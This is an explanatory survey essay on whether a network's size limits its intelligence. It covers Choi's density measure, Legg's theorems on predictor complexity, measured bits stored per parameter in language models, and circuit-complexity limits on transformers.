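Choi's main example is multiplication. A table of the 100 products of single digits takes about 700 bits and has a density of about 0.01. Long multiplication needs the same table and about 100 bits of rules, but it works for numbers of any length. There are 10^(2n) pairs of n-digit numbers, so its density is about 6.6n/800, which passes 1 at about 120 digits and keeps growing. Choi says a system "knows" a field if its density grows without limit as the problems get larger and its description stays the same. A lookup table never meets this definition because it has to grow with every answer it stores.

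Size limits density only for programs without a loop. Such a program has at most 2^C outputs, up to a constant factor in the exponent, so its density can't exceed a constant. Programs with a loop have no such limit, and Choi counts language models among them because software feeds each token they produce back to them. A short program for addition, a language model and a human brain therefore all have unlimited density, so the definition doesn't determine which of them is the most intelligent overall.

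Real models can read only a limited amount of text, and this limit puts an upper bound on the density. Suppose the 140-gigabyte network reads at most a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 and always gives the same output for the same input. It can receive about 2^16,600,000 different inputs, so log N is at most about 16.6 million bits. C is 1.12 trillion bits, so the density is at most about 0.000015. This bound depends on size, but it halves if the network doubles in size, and it only limits how many different texts the network can produce.

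The texts don't even have to be correct, because Choi treats correctness as a separate question and describes a system with unlimited density and wrong answers as "a powerful but poorly calibrated generalizer". Some systems that seem like they should meet the criterion also fail it. A program that tests whether a number is prime works for numbers of any length, but its only outputs are "yes" and "no", so its density never grows and by Choi's criterion it doesn't know which numbers are prime. The same program is a counterexample to Choi's claim that any short rule applied in a loop has unlimited density, a claim meant to avoid the need to calculate Kolmogorov complexity.

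Choi anticipates the objection that the formula merely redefines the word "intelligence", and replies that there is no agreed definition to depart from. Choi argues that if intelligence is a natural kind, the formula measures it, and if not, the formula still measures a real physical quantity that helps to explain things. The second claim is fair, but Choi assumes the first without showing it, and the prime-number program is evidence against it.

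| Definition | What it measures | Can anyone compute it? | Does size enter? | Is there a maximum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg–Hutter score | Expected reward in all computable environments | Only approximately | No | Yes, AIXI's score |
| Chollet | Efficiency in acquiring skill | No | Barely, through relevant priors | None stated |
| Hibbard | Hardest class of opponents mastered | Not in general | No | No |
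| Bennett | How well a policy generalises, judged by its weakness | Yes, for small vocabularies | Only as size of vocabulary | Yes, but unattainable |
| Choi | Independent outputs per bit of description | Sometimes, roughly | Yes, as the divisor | Only without loops or with limited input |

### Is one definition possible?

These definitions differ so much that they may not describe the same thing. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) trace many disputes in AI to two views of intelligence that researchers seldom state. Realists hold that intelligence is a single capacity that all systems have to some degree. Pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each tied to a kind of agent and its surroundings, and that they can't be ranked on a common scale.

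One of the pluralists' examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. This method would work very badly in a forest full of obstacles and landmarks. Realists can answer that ants and humans solve the same problem, planning a path, by different means. Pluralists reply that "path planning" is a description that human observers impose and that the ant faces a different problem.

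The dispute affects whether intelligence can have a bound based on size. A realist can hope to find the highest possible level of intelligence for each amount of memory and computation. On the pluralist view, different limits on memory, time and energy lead to different kinds of strategy that have no common ranking, so no single ceiling can apply to them all. Pluralism also has a drawback, which Oldenburg and her co-authors acknowledge. If every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything, and researchers would do better to study more specific properties, such as how efficient or dangerous a system is.

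In *On the Measure of a Model* (2025), the same three researchers, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They define generality as a model's average performance over a distribution of tasks. They point out that models with higher ARC scores don't reliably do better in LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. They also argue that if overlapping demands explain why performance on different tasks rises together, a hidden trait called intelligence adds nothing to the explanation.

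This is a sensible way to evaluate products, but someone still has to decide which tasks are in the distribution and how often each occurs, as with the weights in the Legg–Hutter score. Dhar and colleagues also define a second measure, generality, which is higher when a model's successes are packed closely together on a scale of difficulty. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond has a generality of about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 4 has only 0.43. Because the much weaker model scores about eight times as high, the measure is of little use unless evaluators also report the model's level of ability.

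The complexity of the model class appears in their theorems only in the margin of error. A richer class makes it harder to infer a model's true average from a limited number of test questions. The theorems don't limit how high that average can be.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, argues that we need a single definition because people need to compare AI systems with one another and with humans, and "more intelligent" should mean the same in both cases. Chen borrows four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: a good definition is close to ordinary usage, exact, scientifically fruitful and simple. By this standard, definitions are more or less satisfactory rather than true or false. After reviewing six candidates, Chen favours defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. Accurate prediction alone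 is not enough, because a weather-forecasting system predicts well but few people would call it intelligent.

Carnap's own example partly supports the other side. He developed the criteria to settle what "probability" means, and concluded that people were using one word for two concepts, the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and an event's long-run frequency, with no broader concept that covers both. "Intelligence" may be in the same position. Chen's two abilities look rather different. Chen accepts that benefit is partly subjective, so whether an animal licking its wound shows intelligence depends on whether the observer believes that licking helps. Prediction is much easier to make exact, since anyone can check a forecast against what happens, and theorists have proved how long a program must be to predict every sequence up to a given complexity.

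## Must a more powerful predictor be a larger program?

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proved that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must be roughly that complex itself. This is the closest thing there is to a theorem linking size to general ability, and it puts an upper bound on what a network of a given bit-size can learn to predict. But the bound rules out very little, because a small predictor with enough time can learn every sequence that anyone could generate in practice.

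### Learning to predict

Legg considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next symbol. It learns to predict a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. It may make any number of mistakes before that point, and nobody needs to know when the mistakes have stopped. Legg also allows the predictor unlimited time and memory, so any remaining limit must come from the program itself.

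Small predictors can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a sequence of a million coin tosses followed by 0s forever has a complexity of about a million bits, because any program that generates it has to contain the tosses. Yet a predictor that always guesses 0 learns it, since all its mistakes fall within the first million symbols. A slightly longer program that looks for a repeating block can learn any sequence that eventually repeats, even if the block is a million random digits long. The complexity of a single sequence therefore doesn't determine how large a predictor must be to learn it. Legg asked whether one small predictor could learn all sequences up to some high complexity.

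### A sequence that defeats any predictor

No predictor can succeed on every sequence, because for each predictor there is a sequence, hardly more complex than the predictor itself, on which every guess is wrong. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor on the symbols so far and writing down the opposite of its next guess, as the unbeatable evader does in Hibbard's guessing game.

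Suppose a predictor guesses whichever symbol has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie, and each symbol in the sequence is the opposite of its guess. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence starts with 1. Now 1 is more common, so the predictor guesses 1 and the next symbol is 0. That makes a tie, so it guesses 0 and the next symbol is 1. The result is 101010…, a very simple pattern, and the predictor gets every symbol wrong.

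The program that generates the opposite sequence is a copy of the predictor plus a few lines that run it and flip its answer. If K(p) is the length of the shortest program that behaves like the predictor p, the sequence has complexity at most K(p) + c, where c is the length of the extra lines and is the same for every predictor.

Guessing at random doesn't help, because the generator can calculate the predictor's probabilities and write down the less likely symbol, so the predictor does no better than someone tossing a coin. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used a version of it in 1963 against Carnap's inductive logic. Putnam thought that a universal method of prediction should eventually detect every pattern a program could generate, and that a program should be able to carry out the method, but no method can meet both requirements.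 The ideal predictor behind AIXI detects every computable pattern only because it is not itself computable.

### About n bits are necessary, and about n are enough

Suppose a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It fails on its opposite sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity greater than n. But the opposite sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c. It follows that

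K(p) > n − c

and a predictor with this power needs about n bits.

Legg also showed that about n bits are enough. Of all the programs of up to n bits, some number h produce symbols forever. Legg's predictor has h built in. To predict the next symbol after k symbols, it runs all the programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have produced k + 1 symbols. It then picks one whose output matches the sequence so far and copies its next symbol. When k is small, these h programs may include some that later stop producing symbols. Once k is large enough, they are only the programs that produce symbols forever, including the one that generates the sequence. Those that generate a different sequence eventually stop matching it, so from some point on every prediction is correct.

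Storing h takes at most n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits. For n = 1,000, that is about 1,021 bits, plus a fixed amount of code. But no general procedure can find h, so the proof doesn't show how to build the predictor. Finding h is at least as hard as the halting problem, which is deciding whether any given program will ever stop. The halting problem is also what makes K(x) incomputable.

Some single sequences also require a large predictor. To construct one, Legg describes a "meta-predictor" that runs all the valid predictors shorter than n bits and always copies the prediction of whichever has made the fewest mistakes so far. Legg then makes each symbol of the sequence the opposite of the meta-predictor's prediction, so the short predictor it copied is also wrong. Because there are only finitely many short predictors, the lowest mistake count among them keeps rising, which means every one of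 them keeps making mistakes forever. No program shorter than n bits can learn this sequence, although the sequence's own complexity is only slightly above n.

### The bound for a neural network

A neural network becomes a predictor in Legg's sense when its weights are frozen and code runs it, turns its output into a guess and always stops. The predictor's complexity is at most the network's size in bits plus the length of the code. A 140-gigabyte network is 1.12 trillion bits, so it can't learn every sequence of complexity up to n if n is much larger than that.

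This holds however well the developers trained the network. It also holds if the network writes a long chain of thought before each guess or keeps adjusting its weights as the sequence goes on, because the code for this is part of the program and is usually short. But if the network can consult outside information, such as a library, that information counts towards the network's size.

The limit may be far lower than the network's size in bits suggests. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned entirely by playing against itself. Its network is large, but the rules of the game and the training algorithm are simple to describe. A short program could therefore reproduce the network by repeating the training, as long as the random numbers used in training also came from a short program. Legg's theorem then sets a low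 limit for AlphaZero, and making the network larger would hardly raise it.

AlphaZero nevertheless plays at a superhuman level. Finzi and colleagues argue that Kolmogorov complexity doesn't capture what such a network has learned, partly because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Someone with only the rules of the game and a limited computer would find the trained network very informative. Finzi and colleagues propose measuring the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. They add that this amount doesn't guarantee success on any particular new task.

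### Time can replace size

Another of Legg's predictors shows how weak the bound is. After n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. It then takes its prediction from the shortest program that reproduces the sequence so far and outputs at least one more symbol. Like Hibbard's predictor, it moves on to the next candidate when one stops matching.

This predictor learns every sequence for which some program can generate the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps, at least for every n past some point. It doesn't need a stored number like h, so its length stays small and fixed however complex the sequence is. Even if the shortest program for a sequence is a trillion bits long, the predictor will start trying that program after a trillion symbols.

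Any sequence it can't learn must be very hard to generate, because every program for that sequence must, again and again, take at least 2^n steps to reach the nth symbol. If this happened at the 100th symbol, a computer that performs a billion billion steps per second would need about 40,000 years to reach it. At the 110th, the time would be about 40 million years. Legg adds that 2^n could be replaced by a faster-growing limit, such as 2^(2^n). If a predictor has unlimited time, its size therefore matters only for sequences that are practically impossible to compute.

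Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, gives a modern counterpart. Leshem's predictor combines the predictions of all "primitive-recursive" forecasters, which are roughly the programs whose loops each repeat a number of times fixed before the loop starts. Many of these programs would take an astronomically long time to run. The predictor starts with one forecaster, adds the others at longer and longer intervals, and gives more weight to those that have made fewer mistakes. On every sequence, its long-run share of mistakes is no higher than that of any forecaster it combines, yet it is a single program of fixed length. Leshem also proves, by an argument much like Putnam's, that no computable predictor can match all computable predictors in this way.

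Some limits on prediction come from the data and do not depend on the program's size. Leshem shows that if a predictor is wrong about at most 11% of a sequence's symbols in the long run, the sequence has a complexity of at most about half a bit per symbol, because the predictor and a list of its mistakes are enough to reconstruct it. If a sequence is more complex than that, every program, however large, is wrong about more than 11% of its symbols in the long run.

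Legg's small predictor would be useless in practice. After 100 symbols, it would have to run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, which is more than 10^60 steps for a single guess. A real network guesses within seconds, so it fails on some sequences that are easy to compute. Anyone with a copy of the network can generate such a sequence by running the network and flipping each guess. But the network's size doesn't explain this failure, since Legg's predictor, which is much smaller and slower, would learn the same sequence.

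Legg notes that his argument also works for measures of complexity that count computing time or memory, provided that flipping one bit adds little complexity. A powerful predictor must be complex by such a measure, but its program can be shorter if it runs for longer. A useful bound on what a real network can predict would therefore have to limit its computation as well as its size in bits.

### A loss of score that depends on size

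The idea of doing the opposite also gives an upper bound on the Legg–Hutter score, the weighted sum of an agent's expected rewards in all computable environments. The calculation below is a worked illustration, not a published theorem. It uses a variant of an environment from *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), which credits the idea to Legg's 2006 paper.

A deterministic agent described by an n-bit program can be placed in an environment that contains a copy of that program. In each cycle, the environment calculates what the agent would do and gives a reward only for a different action. The reward is 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, so the total never exceeds 1. The original agent therefore receives nothing, while another agent that always chooses differently receives the full 1.

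The environment's program consists of the agent's n bits and some fixed code of c bits, so the environment has a weight of at least 2^−(n+c). Let S be the weighted sum of the best scores attainable in each environment. The agent misses all of this environment's contribution to S, so

Υ(agent) ≤ S − 2^−(n+c)

This bound on a measure of general intelligence depends on size. With n = 20 and c = 10, the agent loses at least 2^−30, or about a billionth. For a 140-gigabyte network, the guaranteed loss has more than 300 billion zeros after the decimal point, which makes it too small for any test to detect.

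The bound is weaker still because S adds up the best result in every environment, as if the agent always knew which one it was in. No agent can reach that total, because different environments reward opposite actions, so the calculation doesn't show that the network scores below AIXI. A small agent might lose far more than the guaranteed amount in environments much simpler than this one, but the argument doesn't show how much.

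Legg argues that his theorem carries over to agents, because an agent must predict which actions will lead to rewards in order to get them. This is reasonable for an agent that must succeed in every environment up to complexity n. But the Legg–Hutter score is an average that gives complex environments almost no weight, so an agent can score well without succeeding in all of them. The same opposite-playing trick therefore forces the first kind of agent to have a program of about n bits, but adds almost nothing to the program length needed for a high Legg–Hutter score.

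A narrower measure can be tied to size much more closely. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) studies an agent's "interactivity", which is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex on its own but simple given its past. An agent's behaviour can't be much more complex than the agent that generates it, so the agent's capacity puts an upper bound on its interactivity. The paper also constructs agents whose interactivity grows in proportion to their capacity, so a larger agent can score higher. But an agent could score highly by behaving in a complex and predictable way without achieving anything.

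### Power that no proof can confirm

Legg's last theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about powerful predictors. For any consistent system of axioms and rules rich enough to express the claim "this predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n", there is a value of n beyond which the system contains no proof of the claim for any predictor, even though predictors with this power exist.

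To see why, we can imagine a program that searches all the proofs in the system one by one until it finds a proof that some predictor has this power for n = 1,000,000, and then prints that predictor. The search program is short, since it contains only the axioms, the rules, a proof checker, and the number one million, which takes about 30 bits. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of the predictor it printed. But a predictor with this power has no description much shorter than a million bits, so the search cannot succeed.

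The same contradiction arises whenever n is somewhat larger than the length of the search program. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine. A thousand bits is 125 bytes, about a billionth the size of a 140-gigabyte network.

The proof follows an earlier one by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Chaitin's theorem, which Choi also cites, is that no formal system can prove that a string's Kolmogorov complexity exceeds a certain fixed value. So nobody can prove that a trained network makes full use of its bit-size, because that would require proving that no description of the network is much shorter.

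Unlike most abilities, Legg's kind of power is easier to bound from above than from below. The size of the network's file immediately gives an upper bound, but nobody can prove a lower bound beyond about 1,000, because it would have to hold for every sequence up to that complexity, including those that are nearly impossible to compute.

The theorem limits what can be proved about a predictor, so a network might have the power even though nobody could prove it. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) makes the similar point that incompleteness and the halting problem rule out guarantees for all inputs or within a given proof system, but don't make every individual case unsolvable. A better mathematician, human or AI, would not get round Legg's limit while using the same axioms. Stronger axioms could raise the limit, but any fixed set of axioms would still have one.

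More modest abilities can still be proved. Legg proved that his small, slow predictor learns every sequence within its time limit, and Leshem proved a guarantee for a much larger class of rivals. Legg expected research on very general predictors to become mainly experimental, because the theory would be too complex to work with.

### Can a program recognise intelligence?

Legg's theorem is about proofs of individual claims. Manuel Alfonseca and co-authors argued in 2021 that intelligence is also undecidable, meaning that no program can examine every machine and correctly determine whether it is intelligent. They relied on Rice's theorem, by which a property is undecidable if it depends only on a program's inputs and outputs and if some programs have it and others lack it.

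Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that intelligence probably isn't a property of a program's outputs alone, because speed matters. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people might well have thought it less intelligent, even if the answers had been just as good. Useless loops can always slow a program down without changing its answers, so Rice's theorem, which covers only properties of a program's outputs, doesn't cover a property that requires speed. Fox only conjectures that intelligence requires a time limit, doesn't show that a program could recognise intelligence, and concludes that the question remains open until someone defines intelligence more precisely.

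Legg's definition of power ignores time, so Rice's theorem applies to it. No program can determine, for every predictor, whether it learns all sequences up to complexity n. The question is decidable for networks of up to 1.12 trillion bits, because there are only finitely many of them and some program contains a table of the correct answers. But nobody knows how to fill in the table, and for n much above 1,000, Legg's theorem rules out proving that any "yes" in it is correct.

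## How much can a network of a given size store?

The number of bits in a network's parameters is a firm upper bound on how much information it can store. Most measurements on language models come to between 2 and 4 bits stored per parameter, well below that bound. These limits restrict how many facts a model can recall unaided, but they don't cap its intelligence, because a short rule can replace an enormous table of facts.

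### The counting argument

A file of b bits can have 2^b different contents, so for a fixed architecture there are at most 2^b different networks of that size. Suppose someone tosses a coin N times and wants a network that can report every result. Each of the 2^N possible sequences needs its own network, because one network can't give two different reports. Ten bits allow 1,024 networks, enough for ten tosses. Eleven tosses have 2,048 possible sequences, so ten-bit networks can report at most half of them. With thirty tosses, they can report at most one sequence in a million.

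Better training can't raise this limit, because the argument doesn't depend on how the network is trained. The 140-gigabyte network can store the results of at most 1.12 trillion coin tosses. However, the limit applies only to data without a pattern.

### Fitting arbitrary labels

Counting gives no limit if a weight can be any real number, because there are then infinitely many networks. Theorists have another way to measure capacity in that case. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, studied a single unit, or neuron, that answers "yes" if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and "no" if it is negative. There are 2^N ways to label N patterns "yes" or "no". Building on an older theorem in geometry, Cover showed that a unit with d weights can reproduce exactly

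2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

of these labellings, unless the patterns happen to line up in some special way. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

With two weights, the patterns are points on a plane, and the unit separates them with a straight line through the origin. It can reproduce all 4 labellings of two points, 6 of the 8 labellings of three, 8 of the 16 labellings of four and 10 of the 32 labellings of five. For any number of weights, the unit can reproduce exactly half the labellings when there are twice as many patterns as weights. A large unit can reproduce nearly every labelling of slightly fewer patterns than this, but almost none of slightly more. Cover therefore put the capacity at two patterns per weight. Each label is one bit, so this is two bits per weight, even though the weights have unlimited precision.

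*Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (2025) explains how the physicist Elizabeth Gardner reached the same figure by a different method in 1988. Gardner calculated what fraction of all possible weight settings classify every pattern correctly. The fraction shrinks as the number of patterns grows, and it reaches zero at two random patterns per weight. This figure is an average for random labels. According to *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron*, the capacity can fall below two patterns per weight if similar patterns have different labels.

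The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points for which a network can produce every possible labelling, given the most favourable choice of points. The unit with two weights has a VC dimension of 2, since it can produce all the labellings of two points but not of three. Its capacity in Cover's sense is 4, because Cover requires only half the labellings.

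One engineering rule for estimating a network's capacity counts one bit per parameter in each unit, adds up the units that work side by side, and caps each later layer at the number of bits the previous layer can pass on. The rule is meant as a limit on fitting almost any data, and networks can exceed it on specially chosen points. In *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension*, Maass (1994) constructed networks with W weights whose VC dimension grows as W log W, so each weight adds more in a larger network. Depth can increase the VC dimension further. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) studied networks whose units output zero if their total input is negative and the total itself otherwise. They showed that with W weights in L layers, the largest possible VC dimension lies between constant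 multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W.

These networks don't violate the counting argument, because their weights have many digits. In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) proved that about √N weights are enough to fit N labelled points that are not too close together. Their construction packs many labels into the digits of each weight and uses successive layers to read them out. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a million points need only about 1,000 weights, but each weight needs about 1,000 bits, so the total is still about a million bits. They also proved that networks with so few weights need weights this long. If each of W weights has B bits, the VC dimension is at most of the order of WB + W log W, where the second term accounts for describing which units are connected. Real networks use 16 bits or fewer for most weights, so the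 total number of bits again limits how much they can store.

### What language models store

The theorems don't show how much of this capacity training uses. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured it by training models on invented biographies that gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Specifying one of 67,200 possible birth dates takes about 16 bits. Specifying all six attributes takes about 47 bits, and the place of work adds none because the employer determines it. They used the number of people and the accuracy of a model's answers to calculate the least information the model must have stored.

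Models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact came up 1,000 times in training. At that rate, storing one person's attributes takes about 23 parameters. With only 100 exposures, the figure fell to about 1 bit. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits each did not reduce storage, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact came up 100 times, the model stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. With a special marker in front of the useful text, it stored half as much.

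In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model's predictions allow a compressor to encode the sequence in 200 bits, the model must have stored the other 504. As the number of training sequences increased, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

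The levelling off looks like an upper bound, but Morris and colleagues point out that they measured a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the best possible settings. Later work shows how much the figure depends on training and on the data:

- Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used the same kind of random sequences. A model with 2.2 million parameters stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000, and the figure was still rising slowly. They also trained adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to a model that otherwise stays fixed. Two adapters of nearly equal size stored 3.06 and 2.03 bits per parameter, depending on which parts of the model they modified.
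- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per parameter for small models trained on random labels, and describes its measured maxima as achieved values that don't bound the architecture.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrowest transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that could perfectly memorise a given number of random facts. Its width, the count of numbers used to represent each token, grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, the width was about 19, and the layers that process the tokens had just 4,617 parameters.

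But those parameters can't hold the facts, which amount to about 700,000 bits, because even at 32 bits each they contain fewer than 150,000. Most of the information must be in the table that gives every token its own list of numbers. That table holds 99% of the model's parameters. Across all its parameters, the model stores about 2.2 bits per parameter, and the figure levels off between 2.04 and 2.19 for the larger sets of facts. The result therefore changes our understanding of how wide a network must be, but the total storage stays close to Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate.

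### Eight billion parameters and Wikipedia

A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 16 gigabytes on disk, and by the counting argument it can't store more than that. If it stores 2 bits of information per parameter, it holds 2 gigabytes, and at 3.6 bits it holds 3.6 gigabytes. No proof rules out a better training method that uses more of the remaining space.

English Wikipedia had about 4.5 billion words in February 2024. If a word takes six characters, including the space, and a strong compressor needs about one bit per character, the text compresses to roughly 3.4 gigabytes. The model could just about hold Wikipedia word for word at the higher rate, if it stored nothing else, but not at the lower rate. The facts take up much less space than the wording. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge,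 or 1.75 gigabytes, which a 7-billion-parameter model could hold at 2 bits per parameter. This is a rough estimate, and a model trained on ordinary web text will store less because many facts appear too rarely.

### Stored facts are not skill

Storage limits apply to real models. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts that nobody could work out by reasoning, such as the year a little-known institution was founded. Even if a model can narrow the year to about 500 possibilities, storing the exact answer takes another 9 bits. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size explained about 91% of the variation in scores. Li probably strengthened this link by dropping any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one didn't.

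Newer models did no better on these questions than older models of the same size, but on reasoning tests, developers keep matching old scores with smaller models. Li concludes that reasoning skill, unlike arbitrary facts, can be compressed into fewer parameters. A ceiling on how many facts a model can store is therefore a poor guide to how well a model of that size could reason.

One reason is that a short rule can replace a long table, as in Choi's example of multiplication. For addition, a table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have hundreds of millions of times as many entries as the 16-gigabyte file has bits, but a few lines of code can add any pair. The counting argument proves that a network of a given size cannot represent most possible tables of answers, but nearly all of those tables are patternless. It doesn't prove that any intelligent behaviour is among the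 tables the network cannot represent.

Trained networks do use rules of this kind. Basareh and colleagues included relations that work in both directions, so that if Ann is Ben's sibling, Ben is Ann's. A network that learns the rule needs to store each pair only once, and the networks did need less width for these facts than for random ones. Morris and colleagues found that on ordinary text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity and only then began to improve on text they hadn't seen. They suggest that a model that can no longer store passages separately has to share information between them, which leads to general patterns. If they are right, limited storage may even help a model develop skill.

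A model can also look facts up. An 8-billion-parameter model with a search engine can access far more text than it could store, so its size no longer limits how much information is available to it.

### Why would more neurons help?

Evidence from brains seems to link size and intelligence more closely. Scott Alexander notes in *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* (Astral Codex Ten) that the number of neurons in an animal's cerebral cortex predicts its intelligence better than most other measures, including brain size relative to body size. Crows and parrots are very clever, and their tiny brains are packed with tiny neurons. People with bigger brains have higher IQs on average, and AI systems with more parameters do better on benchmarks. But a typical IQ question involves finding the next shape in a pattern, and extra room for facts shouldn't help with that.

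One explanation is that a larger brain stores more patterns to compare a new problem with. Alexander objects that someone who practises on thousands of such puzzles will have stored more patterns from them than a genius who has seen none, yet the genius will still do better. Small networks support the objection. A 7-million-parameter network solves about 45% of the first ARC puzzles, although it could store only about 3 megabytes at 3.6 bits per parameter.

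Alexander prefers an explanation based on superposition. Brains and networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron helps represent several, and with too few neurons the concepts interfere with one another. This is plausible, but the number of neurons needed may grow slowly with the number of concepts. Basareh and colleagues cite a mathematical result that the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. If each concept has its own direction, a modest increase in width makes room for many more concepts with little overlap. Concepts could still interfere when many are active at once.

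A friend of Alexander's suggests that more neurons can represent a richer set of functions, much as a language with more words can express more complex thoughts. The VC dimension formalises this idea, and it grows with network size. But the extra functions include every way of memorising random labels, so a larger set needn't contain a more intelligent function.

The friend also points out that a system with more components than it needs has many ways to represent the right answer, so it is likely to find one sooner. Basareh and colleagues' experiments fit this idea. Training slowed dramatically as the width approached the minimum, and when they tuned only two of the training settings, the networks had to be much wider to memorise the larger sets of facts. Narrower networks could hold the same facts, but the right parameters were harder to find through training. If brains are similar, animals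 with more neurons could be more intelligent because they learn more easily, even if a smaller brain with the right connections could do just as well.

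## What can a fixed network compute, and do proofs of its limits cap its intelligence?

A single small network can compute anything a computer can, as long as its chain of thought can be any length and it has access to enough of its own text. A single forward pass can compute much less, and theorists have proved that it can't do some simple tasks. But these proofs don't cap a network's intelligence. Some apply only to one pass or to impossibly long prompts, and others depend on unproved assumptions, one of which was found to be false in October 2026.

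### One forward pass as a circuit

Theorists analyse a forward pass by comparing it to a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each take in 0s and 1s and output a single 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen in sequence.

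Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. TC0 is the class of problems that such a family can solve if the depth stays the same for every n and the size grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Multiplying two long numbers is in TC0. Without majority gates, the class shrinks to AC0, which doesn't include the problem of determining whether most input bits are 1.

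*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC0. Each layer computes weighted averages over the tokens (attention), then does a small calculation at each position. A shallow circuit can do the same, using majority gates to add up the many numbers in each average. An 80-layer network therefore corresponds to a stack of 80 shallow circuits, and the stack's depth stays the same however long the prompt is.

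The proofs assume that the network calculates with about log n bits of precision for a prompt of n tokens, or about 20 bits for a million tokens. With fixed precision, the network can't spread its attention evenly over a long enough prompt, because each token's share rounds to zero, and its power drops to AC0. Unlimited precision could make it considerably more powerful, but no real computer has that. The theorems cover encoders, in which every token can attend to every other. Chatbots use decoders, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and without a chain of thought decoders are no more powerful than encoders.

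It is hard to prove that any ordinary task lies outside TC0. Suppose someone rearranges five cups again and again, and a network has to report their final order. This problem is among the hardest in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of n. Most researchers believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fixed network can track the cups through arbitrarily long lists of rearrangements in one pass. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote that it was open whether TC0 even differs from P, the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. P contains NC1, so a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would have answered that question too.

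Membership in TC0 also has little to do with size. It describes what a network can compute as prompts get longer, and it applies equally to networks with a million parameters and networks with a trillion. To show that a network of a given size fails at a given prompt length, theorists count the bits that its parts can pass to one another.

### Failures that depend on size

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies questions like "What is the profession of John's mother?" The prompt first lists everyone's mother and then everyone's profession. To answer, the network has to look up John's mother in the first list and her profession in the second. Mathematicians call this function composition, because the result of one function becomes the input of another.

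Peng and colleagues proved that a single transformer layer can't do this reliably if

H(d + 1)p < n log n

Here H is the number of attention heads, each of which computes its own weighted average of the tokens. Each average consists of d numbers of p bits each, and n is the number of entries in each list.

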